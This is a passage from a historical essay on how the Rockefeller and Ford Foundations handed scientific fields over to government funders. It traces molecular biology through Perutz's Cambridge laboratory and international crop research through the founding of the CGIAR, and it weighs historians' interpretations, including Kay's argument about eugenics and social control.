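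An agency can fund a new institute more easily when its budget is growing. Suppose an agency has a fixed budget of 100 million francs, all of it promised to existing laboratories. A new institute that costs 2 million a year must take the money from one of those laboratories, which may well have allies on the committee. If the budget grows by 20 per cent, the agency has 20 million extra to give away, and the institute can have a tenth of it without any laboratory losing money. A proposal with no chance in 1950 could therefore pass easily in 1960, even if the science had not changed.

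Strasser argues that budget growth explains the timing of the institutes but not the choice of molecular biology. The same agencies could have spent the extra money on oceanography or botany. Larger increases also didn't consistently go with greater prominence, since the MRC had the slowest growth of the four and its Cambridge laboratory became the most famous molecular biology laboratory in the world.

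De Chadarevian discusses the historian Edward Yoxen's two explanations for why governments funded molecular biology after the war. He thought molecular biologists belonged to the new scientific establishment that directed the money, and that a biology which described life as a kind of programme suited the managerial style of post-war research. De Chadarevian objects that the second explanation fits only a narrow set of research, which became dominant in the 1970s.

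Yoxen's first idea works better, and France is a good example. Charles de Gaulle became president in 1958 and created an agency to manage government support for research. García Deister reports that the agency chose Jacques Monod and his colleagues at the Pasteur Institute in Paris to advise on its molecular biology programme. In Britain, the Cambridge scientists made good use of political connections, many dating from the war. British scientists also argued for more money by pointing to a "brain drain" to the United States.

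Governments had their own reasons for spending more on science, but scientists had considerable influence over which research received the money. Foundations may therefore have played a larger role than the budgets suggest, because somebody had to pay for these scientists' work before they were eminent enough to advise a government.

### Techniques without a discipline

Pnina Abir-Am had challenged the Foundation's reputation on other grounds in *The Discourse of Physical Power and Biological Knowledge in the 1930s* (1982). She used three case studies to examine the claim, accepted by many historians at the time, that Weaver's policy had played a central part in the rise of molecular biology. She concluded that Rockefeller money had moved techniques from physics and chemistry into biology but had not created molecular biology.

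In García Deister's account, the Foundation picked capable scientists, who were often good administrators too, and paid them to apply physicists' tools to biological problems in the hope of rapid progress. Abir-Am calls this the "colonisation" of biology by physics. The Foundation was among the steadiest funders of biology between 1930 and 1960, but that doesn't show it was important to the discipline that emerged in the 1960s. In Abir-Am's view, that discipline depended on a new relationship between the power of physics and the knowledge of biologists, and Rockefeller policy only appeared to contribute to it.

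Four historians replied in the same journal. Robert Olby re-examined Weaver's support for Astbury and Pauling, and Ditta Bartels asked whether the policy had succeeded or failed. Yoxen doubted that transferring techniques was the programme's main aim. He believed the Foundation had tried to select problems, experimental systems and methods together, and so to change what counted as an explanation in biology. John Fuerst similarly argued that physics had supplied many of the new field's questions as well as its instruments. If Yoxen and Fuerst are right, the Foundation had a much deeper influence than Abir-Am allows.

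She answered that Yoxen and Fuerst had confused what the officers believed with what they paid for. The officers may well have thought that biology should reduce to physics and chemistry, but the transfer of techniques was what counted when they made grants.

García Deister tests this on a discovery from the Pasteur Institute. In 1961 Monod and François Jacob explained how a bacterium makes the enzymes for digesting milk sugar only when the sugar is present. A repressor molecule normally sits on the DNA and blocks the genes for those enzymes. The sugar disables the repressor by attaching to it, so the cell can read the genes. Historians often present this mechanism, the operon, as the solution to one of the fundamental problems of molecular biology. If the Rockefeller Foundation had set the field's problems, we might expect gene regulation to be among them early on.

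Gene regulation was not on Pauling's list in 1945, when he and Beadle asked the Foundation for $6 million over fifteen years to work on the central problems of biology. In the 1950s Jacob was studying viruses that lie dormant in bacteria, in the attic of the institute, while Monod was studying enzymes on the ground floor. They realised only later that their two sets of results might come from the same phenomenon. Meanwhile, the Foundation supplied apparatus, especially in the mid-1950s, when Monod became head of a new department. Abir-Am seems to be right in this case, since the money bought equipment and the scientists found the problem themselves.

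I would not conclude that the Foundation failed, though, because it never set out to do what Abir-Am says it did not do. Weaver wanted to spread a way of working across biology, and Kohler says explicitly that Weaver did not set out to develop disciplines as such. A discipline also needs jobs, institutes and journals, and in Europe those came around 1960, largely with public money. De Chadarevian similarly argues that the institutions of the late 1950s and 1960s were not simply a by-product of interwar programmes. Her argument leaves open how much the people who built those institutions owed to earlier grants.

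Abir-Am's *The Rockefeller Foundation and the Post-WW2 Transnational Ecology of Science Policy* (2010) attributes the Foundation's influence between the wars partly to a lack of competition. The American government was isolationist and many European governments were bankrupt, so the Foundation worked in what she calls "solitary splendor", with grantees in more than 20 European countries. According to Transatlantic Cultures' *La fondation Rockefeller et le financement international de la science*, over 120 institutions received its money between 1929 and 1939, two-thirds of them outside the United States.

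After 1945, the US government included science in its plans for rebuilding Europe, and European governments recovered enough to pay for their own laboratories. Abir-Am argues that the Foundation failed to adapt to the new science policy, fell back on a "me too" agenda in the 1950s and eventually opted out.

This explanation is hard to distinguish from Weaver's own, that he left because others were now paying. The Foundation withdraws in both, but what it did in the 1950s should help separate them. If Weaver was right, the Foundation should have moved quickly to neglected subjects and countries, whereas a "me too" agenda would have kept it in fields that governments already funded. The record is mixed. The Foundation had taken up crop research early, and most of its remaining biology grants in 1958 went abroad, but it was still making those grants seven years after it had supposedly left.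 Abir-Am is more convincing about the earlier period, because a funder with few rivals will look influential even if its choices are only fairly good.

### How a Cambridge laboratory changed funders

The laboratory that de Chadarevian studied received money from both the Foundation and the government, so we can see fairly closely what each did. Max Perutz, a young chemist from Vienna, joined a small crystallography laboratory in Cambridge in 1936. The next year he began X-ray work on haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Proteins seemed to be the central problem of biology, because all enzymes are proteins and many scientists thought that genes were too. X-ray crystallography was the only method that could, even in principle, reveal their structure. His first results showed that haemoglobin was a roughly round molecule made of two identical halves, when many chemists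 still thought of proteins as shapeless, but he then could get no further.

Perutz's money ran out after Hitler annexed Austria in 1938. Lawrence Bragg, the new head of the Cavendish Laboratory, Cambridge's physics department, had invented the method Perutz was using and was excited by the idea of extending it to living matter. He obtained a Rockefeller grant that supported Perutz from 1939. Perutz recalled in *The Medical Research Council, Laboratory of Molecular Biology* (1996) that the grant "saved my scientific career".

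Perutz gave two accounts of how that support ended. In 1996 he wrote that the Foundation thought the university should pay his salary, which left him out of a job. In a tribute to Bragg, *Dr. M. F. Perutz*, he wrote that Bragg felt they could not go on imposing on the Foundation's generosity. The first account is probably closer to the truth, because de Chadarevian reports that the Foundation also stopped paying its other European grantees in the natural sciences directly after the war.

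Bragg had recommended Perutz for a lectureship at Cambridge towards the end of the war, but the university took nine years to provide it. Bragg nominated Perutz for a fellowship from the chemical company ICI and found a temporary grant for Kendrew, who had joined him in 1945. By 1947 both the fellowship and the grant had nearly run out.

The idea of asking the MRC came from David Keilin, a Cambridge biologist who had lent the two men bench space and who knew the Council's secretary, Sir Edward Mellanby. Bragg took Keilin's advice and met Mellanby for lunch at the Athenaeum, a London club. He told him that Perutz and Kendrew were on a treasure hunt with only the remotest chance of success. If they did succeed, they would learn how life works at the scale of molecules, but any benefit to medicine might take a very long time. Mellanby took the risk, and in October 1947 the Council established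 a research unit with Perutz and Kendrew as its only members. (An obituary, *Max Perutz 1914–2002*, gives more of the credit to Perutz's own "powers of gentle persuasion" over Bragg and Mellanby. Perutz gave it to Keilin and Bragg.)

Perutz gives no sums for either the Rockefeller grant or the Council's first one. In his account of the Council's decision, nobody offered the Foundation's earlier support as a recommendation. Mellanby listened to Bragg, who had a Nobel Prize and ran one of the most famous physics laboratories in the world. The Council was also setting up units at King's and Harwell that year, so it had already decided to put money into biophysics. The Rockefeller grant mattered because it had kept Perutz working in Cambridge long enough to be there when Bragg and Mellanby had lunch.

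### Two funders at once

Perutz says the Foundation's money continued after 1947, until the mid-1960s, and was crucial to the unit's success. According to de Chadarevian, it paid for additional expenses, including fellowships for members to travel to the United States. The British government could not easily replace some of this money, because Britain restricted the use of foreign currency after the war and laboratories needed American grants to buy American instruments. The Foundation bought the unit a set of specialised X-ray cameras in the United States. The Council paid an engineer to design an X-ray tube with a beam ten times stronger than any on the market. Perutz thought that the cameras and the tube together made it possible to solve the first protein structures.

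The two funders didn't always work together so well. In 1948 the Council refused to let Perutz accept a Rockefeller fellowship to visit American laboratories, because it wanted to show that British science could stand on its own and expected Americans to come to Britain instead. Perutz later said that on that trip he might have learned from Pauling that a particular chemical bond in proteins is flat. Not knowing this, the Cambridge group published a wrong structure for the protein chain, and Pauling then found the right one.

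The government was at least as patient as the Foundation in this case, although admirers of foundations often say that they are more patient than governments. The Foundation had supported Perutz directly for six or seven years. The Council then waited another ten, until Kendrew produced the first rough structure of a protein in 1957. The protein was myoglobin, which stores oxygen in muscle. Perutz praised Harold Himsworth, who succeeded Mellanby in 1949, for backing the unit through "many lean years when we had little to show". Himsworth could do so because Perutz reported to him personally and not to a committee, and because Himsworth negotiated the Council's grant directly with the Treasury. In that respect he was more like Weaver than like the head of an agency that relies on peer review.

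### The proposal of 1958

The unit soon outgrew the Cavendish. Crick joined it, then Watson and several others, and by 1956 Perutz was begging for bench space in a butterfly museum and a disused cyclotron room. He considered asking the Council for a building but had too little to show. No one had yet solved a protein structure, the evidence for how DNA copies itself was incomplete, and the unit was weak in biochemistry.

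That changed in 1957, when Kendrew had his myoglobin structure and, in the United States, Matthew Meselson and Arthur Kornberg produced evidence that DNA copies itself as Watson and Crick had predicted. Frederick Sanger, a Cambridge biochemist who had just worked out the full sequence of the protein insulin, also agreed to join the group. In 1958 Crick and Perutz proposed a new laboratory to the Council. When Perutz came to present the plans, a member told him the report was the most interesting he had ever read, and the Council approved the plans that day.

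In de Chadarevian's less triumphant account, the unit faced a serious crisis in the physics department and saw a new, independent laboratory as the only solution. The double helix played only a small part in the negotiations. It became the founding event of molecular biology during and after them, partly because it helped the scientists explain what their new field was. The university also made decisions slowly and gave every faculty a voice, so a project that belonged to no single department had trouble winning approval. As a result, the laboratory grew up mainly outside the university.

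I think both accounts are right about different things. The shortage of space explains why Perutz asked, and the results of 1957 gave him a much better case. The Council could approve his request in a single day because its budget was on the way to tripling. The Laboratory of Molecular Biology moved into its new building in February 1962, with about 30 scientists paid by the Council and about as many students and visitors. Perutz, Kendrew, Crick and Watson all won Nobel Prizes that autumn.

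### Who was ready

Something similar happened at other places in Strasser's comparison. Monod had Rockefeller apparatus in his laboratory before de Gaulle's new agency asked for his advice. Delbrück, who credited the Foundation with his move from physics to biology, helped found the institute in Cologne. These cases might suggest that the Foundation had chosen the people whom governments would later back.

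But these examples have the same weakness as Beadle's count of Nobel laureates. The Foundation funded so many biologists that some of them would have founded institutes even if the grants had made no difference.

We can judge the grant's effect on Perutz a little better, because we know roughly what his alternatives were. In 1938 he was a foreign research student with no income, working on a problem that most chemists thought hopeless, at a university that would not employ him for years. By 1945 Bragg could find him a company fellowship, but by then he had been working on haemoglobin for eight years. Bragg was persuasive and might have found another funder in 1938, but it is easy to imagine Perutz leaving the field instead. The Rockefeller grant is probably why Cambridge had a protein group for the government to take over. It doesn't seem to have affected how much money the government had,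 or whether it wanted to spend some of it on biophysics. Without Perutz, the MRC would probably still have opened its units at King's and Harwell in 1947, and spent the Cambridge money on something else.

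## The view that shared institutions bring governments in: the Green Revolution

The Rockefeller grant to Max Perutz kept one scientist at work until a British public body was ready to pay him. In crop research, the Rockefeller and Ford Foundations had founded four research institutes by 1967, each with its own staff and governing board. In 1971 a group of governments and development banks agreed to share the cost of running them. One possible lesson is that a handoff works when the founders build something governments can join. A minister can help fund an existing institute without having to design or manage it, and can stop if it disappoints.

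The foundations' experience supports this view, because they tried other arrangements first and had trouble getting governments to pay for them. But governments were involved in this research from the start, and the United States was funding all four institutes before the CGIAR existed.

### One country at a time

The Rockefeller Foundation began its crop research in Mexico in 1943, under an agreement with the Mexican ministry of agriculture. Norman Borlaug, the programme's wheat breeder, told a US Senate committee in 1979 that the Mexican government had asked for it. According to the historian Gabriela Soto Laveaga's chapter in Curry and Lorek's *CIMMYT's Early Years* (2024), the partners wanted to train Mexican scientists, grow more food and secure steady funding for the country's experiment stations. Those stations already existed, so the Foundation was adding to public research that Mexico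 had started.

Warren Weaver seems to have been mainly a supervisor. The programme belonged to his division, but J. George Harrar led the team in Mexico. The CGIAR's own history, Selçuk Özgediz's *The CGIAR at 40* (2012), mentions Weaver only as Harrar's director in New York, when the two were considering what to do in Asia.

The team worked on wheat, maize, beans and potatoes. Progress was slow, and Borlaug did not have a short-stemmed wheat until 1955. By 1960 the programme had trained more than 800 Mexican scientists. At the start of 1961 the Mexican government merged the programme with its own research institute, taking over the staff and the research. The handoff was small, and it was planned, because the Foundation had always meant to leave.

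The Foundation started similar programmes in Colombia in 1950, Chile in 1955 and India in 1956. Each was an agreement with one government about that country's farms, which left other governments no obvious way to contribute. But the seeds were useful in many countries, and in 1958 the Foundation set up two international programmes to improve maize and wheat. According to the historian Bruce Jennings, whom Soto Laveaga quotes, the international programmes floundered partly because they depended on each host government's cooperation.

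### The rice institute

Harrar and Weaver proposed a rice institute for Asia. The Rockefeller Foundation would put up the buildings, and the main rice-growing countries would pay the running costs. Özgediz reports that the proposal was not well received in Asia. If the governments had agreed, they would have taken over the funding from the foundation on the day the institute opened.

Harrar found another foundation instead. Forrest "Frosty" Hill, a vice-president of the Ford Foundation, took the same commuter train to New York as Harrar. Ford had been paying for village development projects in Asia, and Hill believed a lack of suitable farm technology was holding them back. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, Ford's endowment was four times the size of Rockefeller's, but Rockefeller had more experience in agriculture. So Ford paid for the buildings, and Rockefeller provided the scientists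 and paid the running costs.

The International Rice Research Institute (IRRI) was founded at Los Baños in the Philippines in 1960 and opened in 1962. The Philippine government gave some support and recognised it as an international organisation. IRRI was the first international centre, meaning a self-governing institute that does crop research for many countries. Harrar chaired its board and Hill was a member.

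### Mexico again, then Nigeria and Colombia

The Mexican president, Adolfo López Mateos, visited IRRI and heard that its founders had modelled it on the Rockefeller programme in his own country. At a farewell dinner for the programme's staff, he said he was confused that they were leaving, and urged the foundations to help create an international centre for wheat and maize in Mexico. (Soto Laveaga places the dinner in 1960, but Özgediz dates the visit to 1962, which fits better with the year IRRI opened.)

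López Mateos and the Rockefeller Foundation created such an institute in 1963. The partners soon disagreed about administration and how to divide resources, and the institute could not attract other funders. In 1966 the partners replaced it with the International Maize and Wheat Improvement Center (CIMMYT), which had its own board and was independent of the Mexican government. The scientists and crops were largely the same. The main change was who controlled the institute, and within five years it had several new donors.

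This is some of the best evidence that an institution's form matters. It is not conclusive, because CIMMYT's wheat was also doing very well in Asia by then, and donors might have funded a less independent institute with the same results.

There was another reason for independence in Nigeria, where the foundations were planning a centre for the farming systems of the humid tropics. In November 1965 Ford's representative there, David Heaps, warned that politicians were already fighting over the University of Ibadan's money. He advised against any formal tie between the university and the new institute. Nigeria had two coups in 1966, and the east declared independence in May 1967. The foundations went ahead anyway, and the government issued the decree creating the International Institute of Tropical Agriculture (IITA) that July. The International Center for Tropical Agriculture (CIAT), for the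 lowland tropics of the Americas, followed in Colombia the same year.

| Centre | Founded | Who paid for the buildings | Who paid the running costs at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRRI, Philippines | 1960 | Ford | Rockefeller |
| CIMMYT, Mexico | 1966 | Rockefeller | Rockefeller and Ford |
| IITA, Nigeria | 1967 | Ford (over $14 million) | Rockefeller and Ford |
| CIAT, Colombia | 1967 | Rockefeller | Rockefeller, joined by Ford in 1969 |

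### Short plants and large harvests

Older varieties of wheat and rice are tall. When a farmer gives them a lot of fertiliser, they grow heavier heads of grain on long, weak stems, and many fall over before the harvest. A semi-dwarf variety carries genes that keep the stem short, so it can hold up a heavier head, and more of the plant's growth goes into grain instead of straw. A farmer can therefore use much more fertiliser and get a larger crop. Borlaug's dwarfing genes for wheat came from Japan.

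Mexican farmers received the new wheat in about 1961, and the country's yields doubled in seven years. Pakistan's harvest rose from 3.9 million tons in 1966 to 7.1 million in 1971. IRRI released its first semi-dwarf rice, IR8, in 1966. Five years later, high-yielding varieties covered 43 per cent of the rice land in the Philippines, 25 per cent in Pakistan and Malaysia, and 10 per cent in India and Indonesia. IR8 needed a lot of fertiliser and new irrigation, so the gains were not due to the seed alone. Critics later argued that richer farmers and agribusiness gained most.

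An aid official could easily explain these results to a finance ministry. William Gaud, head of the American aid agency USAID, gave the Green Revolution its name in a speech in March 1968. As Lucas Mueller recounts in Curry and Lorek's *Science as Development* (2024), Gaud contrasted it with the "violent Red Revolutions" and called for it to spread and become permanent. In 1970 Borlaug won the Nobel Peace Prize, and IRRI and CIMMYT shared a science prize from UNESCO, the UN's agency for education and science.

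The record was much weaker outside wheat and rice. Derek Byerlee and Greg Edmeades, in their chapter of Curry and Lorek's *Science in the System* (2024), describe a project that began in the Mexican highlands in 1967 to raise farmers' maize yields. Even after more than twenty years of maize research in Mexico, the scientists could not find an improved variety that did better than the ones local farmers had bred. In Nigeria and Colombia, research had barely begun by 1971. So the donors who joined that year had good evidence about two crops and were trusting that the same kind of institute would succeed with others.

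### Bellagio

The foundations' successful centres were becoming expensive to support. By 1971 each foundation was giving about $3 million a year to the four centres, whose core budgets (money a centre may spend as it sees fit) came to $10 million. Planners expected those budgets to reach $16 million by 1975. According to *From working collections to the World Germplasm Project*, the foundations wanted the centres to continue but did not see themselves as permanent backers. The Rockefeller Archive Center traces this attitude to an old principle in Rockefeller philanthropy that "the aim of those who help should be to make their help unnecessary".

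In April 1969 the Rockefeller Foundation invited the heads of the main aid organisations to its villa in Bellagio, Italy. They included Robert McNamara of the World Bank, Addeke Boerma of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and Paul Hoffman of the UN Development Programme (UNDP). The heads of the American, British, Canadian, French, Japanese and Swedish aid agencies also came, along with officials from the regional development banks. Apart from the UN's Economic Commission for Africa, Mueller lists no delegation from the countries whose farmers the research was supposed to help.

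The guests disagreed about what remained to be done. Lowell Hardin, an agricultural economist who worked for Ford, argued that once harvests had grown, the main problems would be marketing, trade and the distribution of income, which science would not solve. Others thought food was still the problem, and Will Myers, a Rockefeller vice-president, warned of a world "engulfed in a sea of famine" by the end of the century.

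Technical staff from the agencies met in February 1970 and ranked subjects by how badly they needed research. Mueller finds that the discussion of trade and markets had ended by then, and that the experts were planning how to take better crops to drier regions and poorer farmers. They agreed on the need for research but not on its purpose. For example, some experts saw groundnuts as food for hungry people in dry regions, and others saw them as a crop farmers could sell for export, but both groups could support an institute that bred them.

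This is probably partly why so many governments could join. A land reform programme would have forced them to choose between rival ideas of development, but each could fund a plant-breeding centre for its own reasons. The drawback was that the group left aside some of the questions Hardin had raised.

### What the World Bank, the UN agencies and USAID wanted

McNamara wanted a reliable source of money for the centres and raised the idea of a consortium at Bellagio. In October 1969 he wrote to Boerma and Hoffman proposing that their three organisations support regional research institutes over the long term. He named the four that Ford and Rockefeller were funding and said that their needs were outgrowing the foundations' means. He also wanted new institutes for subjects such as livestock and water. He did not want the three organisations to design or manage research, and he expected governments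 and foundations to provide most of the money. The World Bank's board needed a lot of persuading before it agreed to contribute from the Bank's income.

Boerma was enthusiastic about agriculture, which he said had risen from "neglected stepchild" to "deus ex machina" in development. But the planners disagreed over whether the FAO or the World Bank should lead the new group. The Bank eventually provided the chairman and the main secretariat, while the FAO provided a secretariat for the scientific advisers. Hoffman accepted McNamara's proposal in principle, and UNDP joined the Bank and the FAO as a sponsor. UNDP also had its own interest in nutrition. After a meeting with Borlaug in 1971, it paid for years of work at CIMMYT on maize with better protein.

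USAID made the most useful offer. Its head, John Hannah, seconded McNamara's suggestion at the first Bellagio meeting and said that the United States would consider paying up to 25 per cent of whatever the group raised. This worked like a matching grant, with one American dollar available for every three that others gave, so a country that increased its contribution would also bring in more American money. Dana Dalrymple, who represented USAID at the CGIAR, recalls McNamara saying in 2004 that Hannah had been the real risk-taker. A worried budget officer at the agency once asked Dalrymple whether a ceiling of $50 million a year would be enough.

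In April 1970 the heads of the agencies met again and agreed on the outline of a consultative group. They were preparing to take over much of the cost, but they still relied on the foundations' experience and said the foundations would have to take the lead in making sure any new institute was well managed.

### Which governments hesitated

The World Bank held a preparatory meeting in January 1971, which 28 delegations attended. Britain and the United States were the only national governments ready to join. Also ready were the three sponsors, Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), which is a public body, and the Ford, Rockefeller and Kellogg Foundations.

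At the group's first formal meeting, on 19 May, Canada, Denmark, France, West Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden joined, along with the African and Inter-American development banks. That made 17 members. The other delegations attended as observers.

Japan was at Bellagio in 1969 but was not among the 17, although by 1980 it was one of the ten largest donors. France joined in May but does not appear among the ten largest donors in any decade up to 2010. France may have had less use for the new centres because it already ran its own research programmes on tropical crops. Britain also had its own programmes and still joined early, so this can't be the whole explanation.

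According to Özgediz, donors argued before joining over how a loose group could provide the stable money that long-term research needs, whether to pool their contributions, and how much say the foundations should keep in managing the centres. Poorer countries also needed some way to take part, so the planners gave them five seats, which governments from the FAO's developing regions would hold for two years at a time.

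### The terms of 1971

Donors gave up little by joining. Each donor decided every year how much to give and to which centres. The group had no quotas, no common fund and no power to bind its members, and it made decisions by consensus. McNamara had suggested a "consortium", but the planners chose "consultative group" because it sounded like less of a commitment.

A government that had $1 million for crop research and cared mainly about West Africa could give the whole sum to the centre in Nigeria and nothing to the one in Colombia. If its parliament cut the aid budget the next year, the government could reduce the grant without asking the other members. This freedom was a risk to the scientists, because the centre in Nigeria would then have to find the money elsewhere.

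The centres remained separate organisations. Each had an international board, hired its own staff and planned its own research. The group was not a legal body.

Most of the donors' representatives were not scientists, so they appointed a Technical Advisory Committee of 12 people, half of them from developing countries. Its chairman was Sir John Crawford, an Australian economist who advised McNamara. Its members included Harrar, by then the Rockefeller Foundation's president, and M. S. Swaminathan, who led India's main agricultural research institute. The committee recommended priorities, judged proposals for new centres and advised on how well existing ones were working. It was careful about expansion, and between 1971 and 1976 it considered fish farming eleven times, vegetables nine times and the water buffalo seven times.

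The committee had influence because most of the money was core funding, which centres could spend without restrictions. According to Özgediz, core funding made up about 70 per cent of the total in the early years. A centre that followed the committee's advice could expect donors to fund its general budget, and it could then take on slow or risky work. CIMMYT's breeders, for example, selected shorter maize plants over fifteen growing seasons, which reduced the plants' height by a metre and raised potential yields by 60 per cent when farmers planted densely. Restricted money later outgrew core funding, and donors gained more control over the research.

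### Who paid in the 1970s

Donors gave the centres $21 million in 1972. They intended to give $33 million for 1974, according to the World Bank's *CGIAR Meeting, November 1-2, 1973* (1973). The World Bank's *Consultative Group Meeting, October 30-31, 1974* (1975) put the figure for 1975 at about $45 million. Funding reached $141 million by 1980. The number of donors rose to 29 and the number of centres to 13.

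Özgediz gives totals for the ten largest donors from 1971 to 1980 but not for all donors together, so the shares below are based on an estimate that the group received about $590 million in all. The estimate assumes that funding grew steadily from $21 million in 1972 to $141 million in 1980, or about 27 per cent a year. The sums for 1974 and 1975 are close to that path.

| Donor | Given 1971–80 | Estimated share |
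|---|---|---|
| United States | $134.7 million | 23 per cent |
| World Bank | $54.9 million | 9 per cent |
| Canada | $46.2 million | 8 per cent |
| West Germany | $44.0 million | 7 per cent |
| Inter-American Development Bank | $36.0 million | 6 per cent |
| Britain | $30.5 million | 5 per cent |
| UNDP | $23.9 million | 4 per cent |
| Rockefeller Foundation | $22.8 million | 4 per cent |
| Ford Foundation | $21.6 million | 4 per cent |
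| Japan | $20.3 million | 3 per cent |

The American share was therefore close to the 25 per cent that Hannah had offered. The two foundations together gave $44.4 million, between 7 and 8 per cent of the total. In 1971 their $6 million had equalled about 60 per cent of the four centres' core budgets. If they gave about $5 million in 1980, their annual average for the decade, that was less than 4 per cent of the year's total.

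The foundations also seem to have reduced their giving from $6 million a year to an average of about $5 million, while prices were rising quickly. They kept the centres going with less of their own money, as they had intended.

In the 1970s, other donors gave about twelve dollars for every dollar from the foundations. The foundations may not have attracted all of that money, since governments might have given some of it anyway. The ratio also leaves out what the foundations had spent before 1971, including the $14 million for the buildings in Nigeria.

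### Byerlee and Lynam's account

Derek Byerlee and John Lynam's 2020 article in *World Development* departs from the familiar account, in which two foundations invented the international centre, proved that it worked and then persuaded governments to pay. The 1818 Society advertised their talk on the article to World Bank alumni as a "revisionist prehistory" in *The Development of the International Center Model for Agricultural Research* (2020). Byerlee had worked for CIMMYT and the World Bank, and Lynam for the centre in Colombia and the Rockefeller Foundation.

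According to Soto Laveaga, they trace the idea of a central institute for crop improvement to about 1951, well before López Mateos spoke at the farewell dinner. Byerlee and Edmeades credit Ricardo Acosta, a Mexican government official who proposed an international institute for maize research in 1950. They call his proposal the catalyst for the whole model, from IRRI and CIMMYT to the CGIAR.

Byerlee and Lynam also describe CIMMYT as a merger of three existing activities: an international wheat programme that worked in partnership with the FAO, a loose federation of maize programmes in different countries, and basic research in Mexico. The FAO and national research services therefore took part in the work before the centre existed. *The birth of CIMMYT* likewise credits the groundwork to regional and country programmes that the Rockefeller Foundation "and other agencies" supported.

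This account weakens the foundations' claim to have invented the model more than their claim to have put it into practice. Acosta's proposal came thirteen years before the institute of 1963, which the Rockefeller Foundation helped create. Rockefeller and Ford then paid for CIMMYT, which replaced that institute. Using physics in biology was likewise a common idea before Weaver funded it.

### American money before the CGIAR

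USAID's early payments are harder to reconcile with the familiar account. A draft table the agency prepared in March 1975, now in the World Bank (1975) files, lists what it gave each centre towards core and capital costs.

| Year | IRRI | CIMMYT | IITA | CIAT | Newer centres | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | – | $0.43m | – | – | – | $0.4m |
| 1970 | $0.48m | $0.63m | $0.32m | $0.26m | – | $1.7m |
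| 1971 | $1.00m | $0.77m | $0.54m | $0.68m | – | $3.0m |
| 1972 | $0.75m | $1.09m | $0.75m | $0.72m | $0.20m | $3.5m |
| 1973 | $0.73m | $1.50m | $1.20m | $0.88m | $1.09m | $5.4m |
| 1974 | $1.10m | $1.35m | $1.50m | $0.95m | $2.10m | $7.0m |

By 1971 USAID was giving the four centres about as much as either foundation. Together the three gave roughly $9 million, against core budgets of $10 million. The centres were therefore not in immediate danger when the CGIAR began, but the foundations and USAID could not cover the growth that planners expected over the next four years or the new institutes that McNamara wanted.

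The table also shows that the foundations' lead was short in some places. In the Philippines, they had paid for about ten years before USAID contributed to the institute's budget. In Nigeria, the research programme started in 1970, the same year as the first US government payment. By then the foundations had planned the centre, negotiated with the government through two coups and paid for the buildings, but they had hardly begun to fund research on their own.

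So the US government had already begun the handoff, by paying the centres directly, before the donors founded the CGIAR. The CGIAR made a bigger difference for countries such as Canada, West Germany and Sweden, which had no comparable tie to the centres and now had a simple way to support them.

### Would governments have paid anyway?

Governments had their own reasons to fund farming in poorer countries. They feared famine in South Asia and communist revolutions among hungry peasants. Aid for agriculture was growing in any case. In 1973 McNamara announced that the World Bank would lend $4.4 billion for agriculture from 1974 to 1979, up from $3.1 billion over the previous five years. Growing budgets made it easier to agree to something new, as they had with the European molecular biology institutes of about 1960.

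The link between the foundations' work and the later public money is still much clearer here than in molecular biology, where the Rockefeller grant to Perutz played no visible part in the British decision to fund him. In his 1969 letter, McNamara named the four centres, said who was paying for them and asked other organisations to help. Without those centres he might well have found money for agricultural research, but it would probably have gone through national programmes like those that France, Britain and the United States already ran.

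Two centres that joined the CGIAR later help to show how much depended on a foundation going first, because governments were more willing to join an institute than to start one. In the 1970s the donors were reluctant to set up an institute for research on food policy, so Ford, Rockefeller and Canada's IDRC founded the International Food Policy Research Institute themselves, and the CGIAR began funding it in 1980. The CGIAR also declined to create an institute for irrigation. Ford led a group of donors that opened one in Sri Lanka in 1984, and the CGIAR took it in several years later.

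Most of the other centres that joined in the 1970s had different origins. The potato centre in Peru grew out of a USAID-funded research programme. West African governments already had an association for rice, and the CGIAR paid for its field trials. Germany's aid agency set up a service to strengthen national research systems, which opened in 1980 and closed in 2004 because it performed poorly. Governments could evidently start centres without a foundation's money once the model existed, though they sometimes relied on a foundation's staff. The donors asked the Ford Foundation to set up the new centre for dry regions in India, and the Rockefeller Foundation quickly established a laboratory for animal diseases in Kenya. The World Bank took on the companion livestock centre in Ethiopia, where political upheaval, an unclear plan and the Bank's inexperience delayed the work.

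## The view that funders change the science they pay for

Governments took over most of the cost of American molecular biology and international crop research, but the science they funded may have differed from what the foundations had supported. Some historians think the foundations had already settled the purposes of these fields, and that governments inherited those purposes along with the scientists. Others stress that a new funder brings its own rules and interests, which can take a field far from what its founder wanted. The longer a founder's purposes last after its grants stop, the more responsible it is for the field's later work, and if they last for decades, its responsibility is greater than its modest spending would suggest.

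### Kay on social control

Lily Kay, a historian of science at MIT, gave the best-known version of the first argument in *The Molecular Vision of Life* (1993), a history of biology at Caltech under Rockefeller patronage. Kay held that the Foundation wanted a science that experts could use to manage human behaviour, and that this aim helped decide which kind of biology prospered. The book drew a hostile review, Robert Sinsheimer's *Caltech's Visions?* (1993), from a biophysicist who had worked at Caltech for twenty years. In the passages he quotes, Kay calls molecular biology "mission-oriented basic research" and says that eugenic goals played a significant role in the design of the programme. (Eugenics was the movement to improve the human race by controlling who had children.)

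Kay's evidence about the officers is good. The Rockefeller Foundation also published Weaver's questions to the trustees about breeding superior men and rationalising human behaviour, almost word for word, in its *Annual Report 1933*. The Foundation also said there that it now favoured subjects bearing on human behaviour, "with the aim of control through understanding". Kohler had described a similar outlook in 1976, when he found that the Foundation's leaders valued the social sciences because they might help create a rational social order.

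The Foundation also paid for research with close ties to eugenics. In 1933 its medical division sent $3,000 to the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute of Anthropology in Berlin, a centre of German eugenics, for work on twins and on how poisons affect heredity.

But Weaver's division is a weaker example. In the mid-1920s another officer, Edwin Embree, had started a programme in "human biology" that covered human genetics, racial biology and brain research, with a large grant for work on mammalian genetics and racial hybrids. Kohler reports that this programme did not survive the reorganisation of 1928, partly because it dealt with the more controversial fringes of the subject, and that the officers agreed to close what was left. If the Foundation had mainly wanted a science of human breeding, Embree's programme would have been a much more direct route than paying for ultracentrifuges.

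CounterPunch's *The Meaning of Life* (2017) takes a fuller version of the passage about control from Kay's book and attributes it to Max Mason. This version makes a similar distinction. Mason gave the social sciences the task of rationalising "social control", and the natural and medical sciences the task of studying what underlay "personal understanding and personal control". Kay could fairly answer that these were branches of one plan, but Mason was not asking biologists to run society.

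### From the officers' aims to the laboratory

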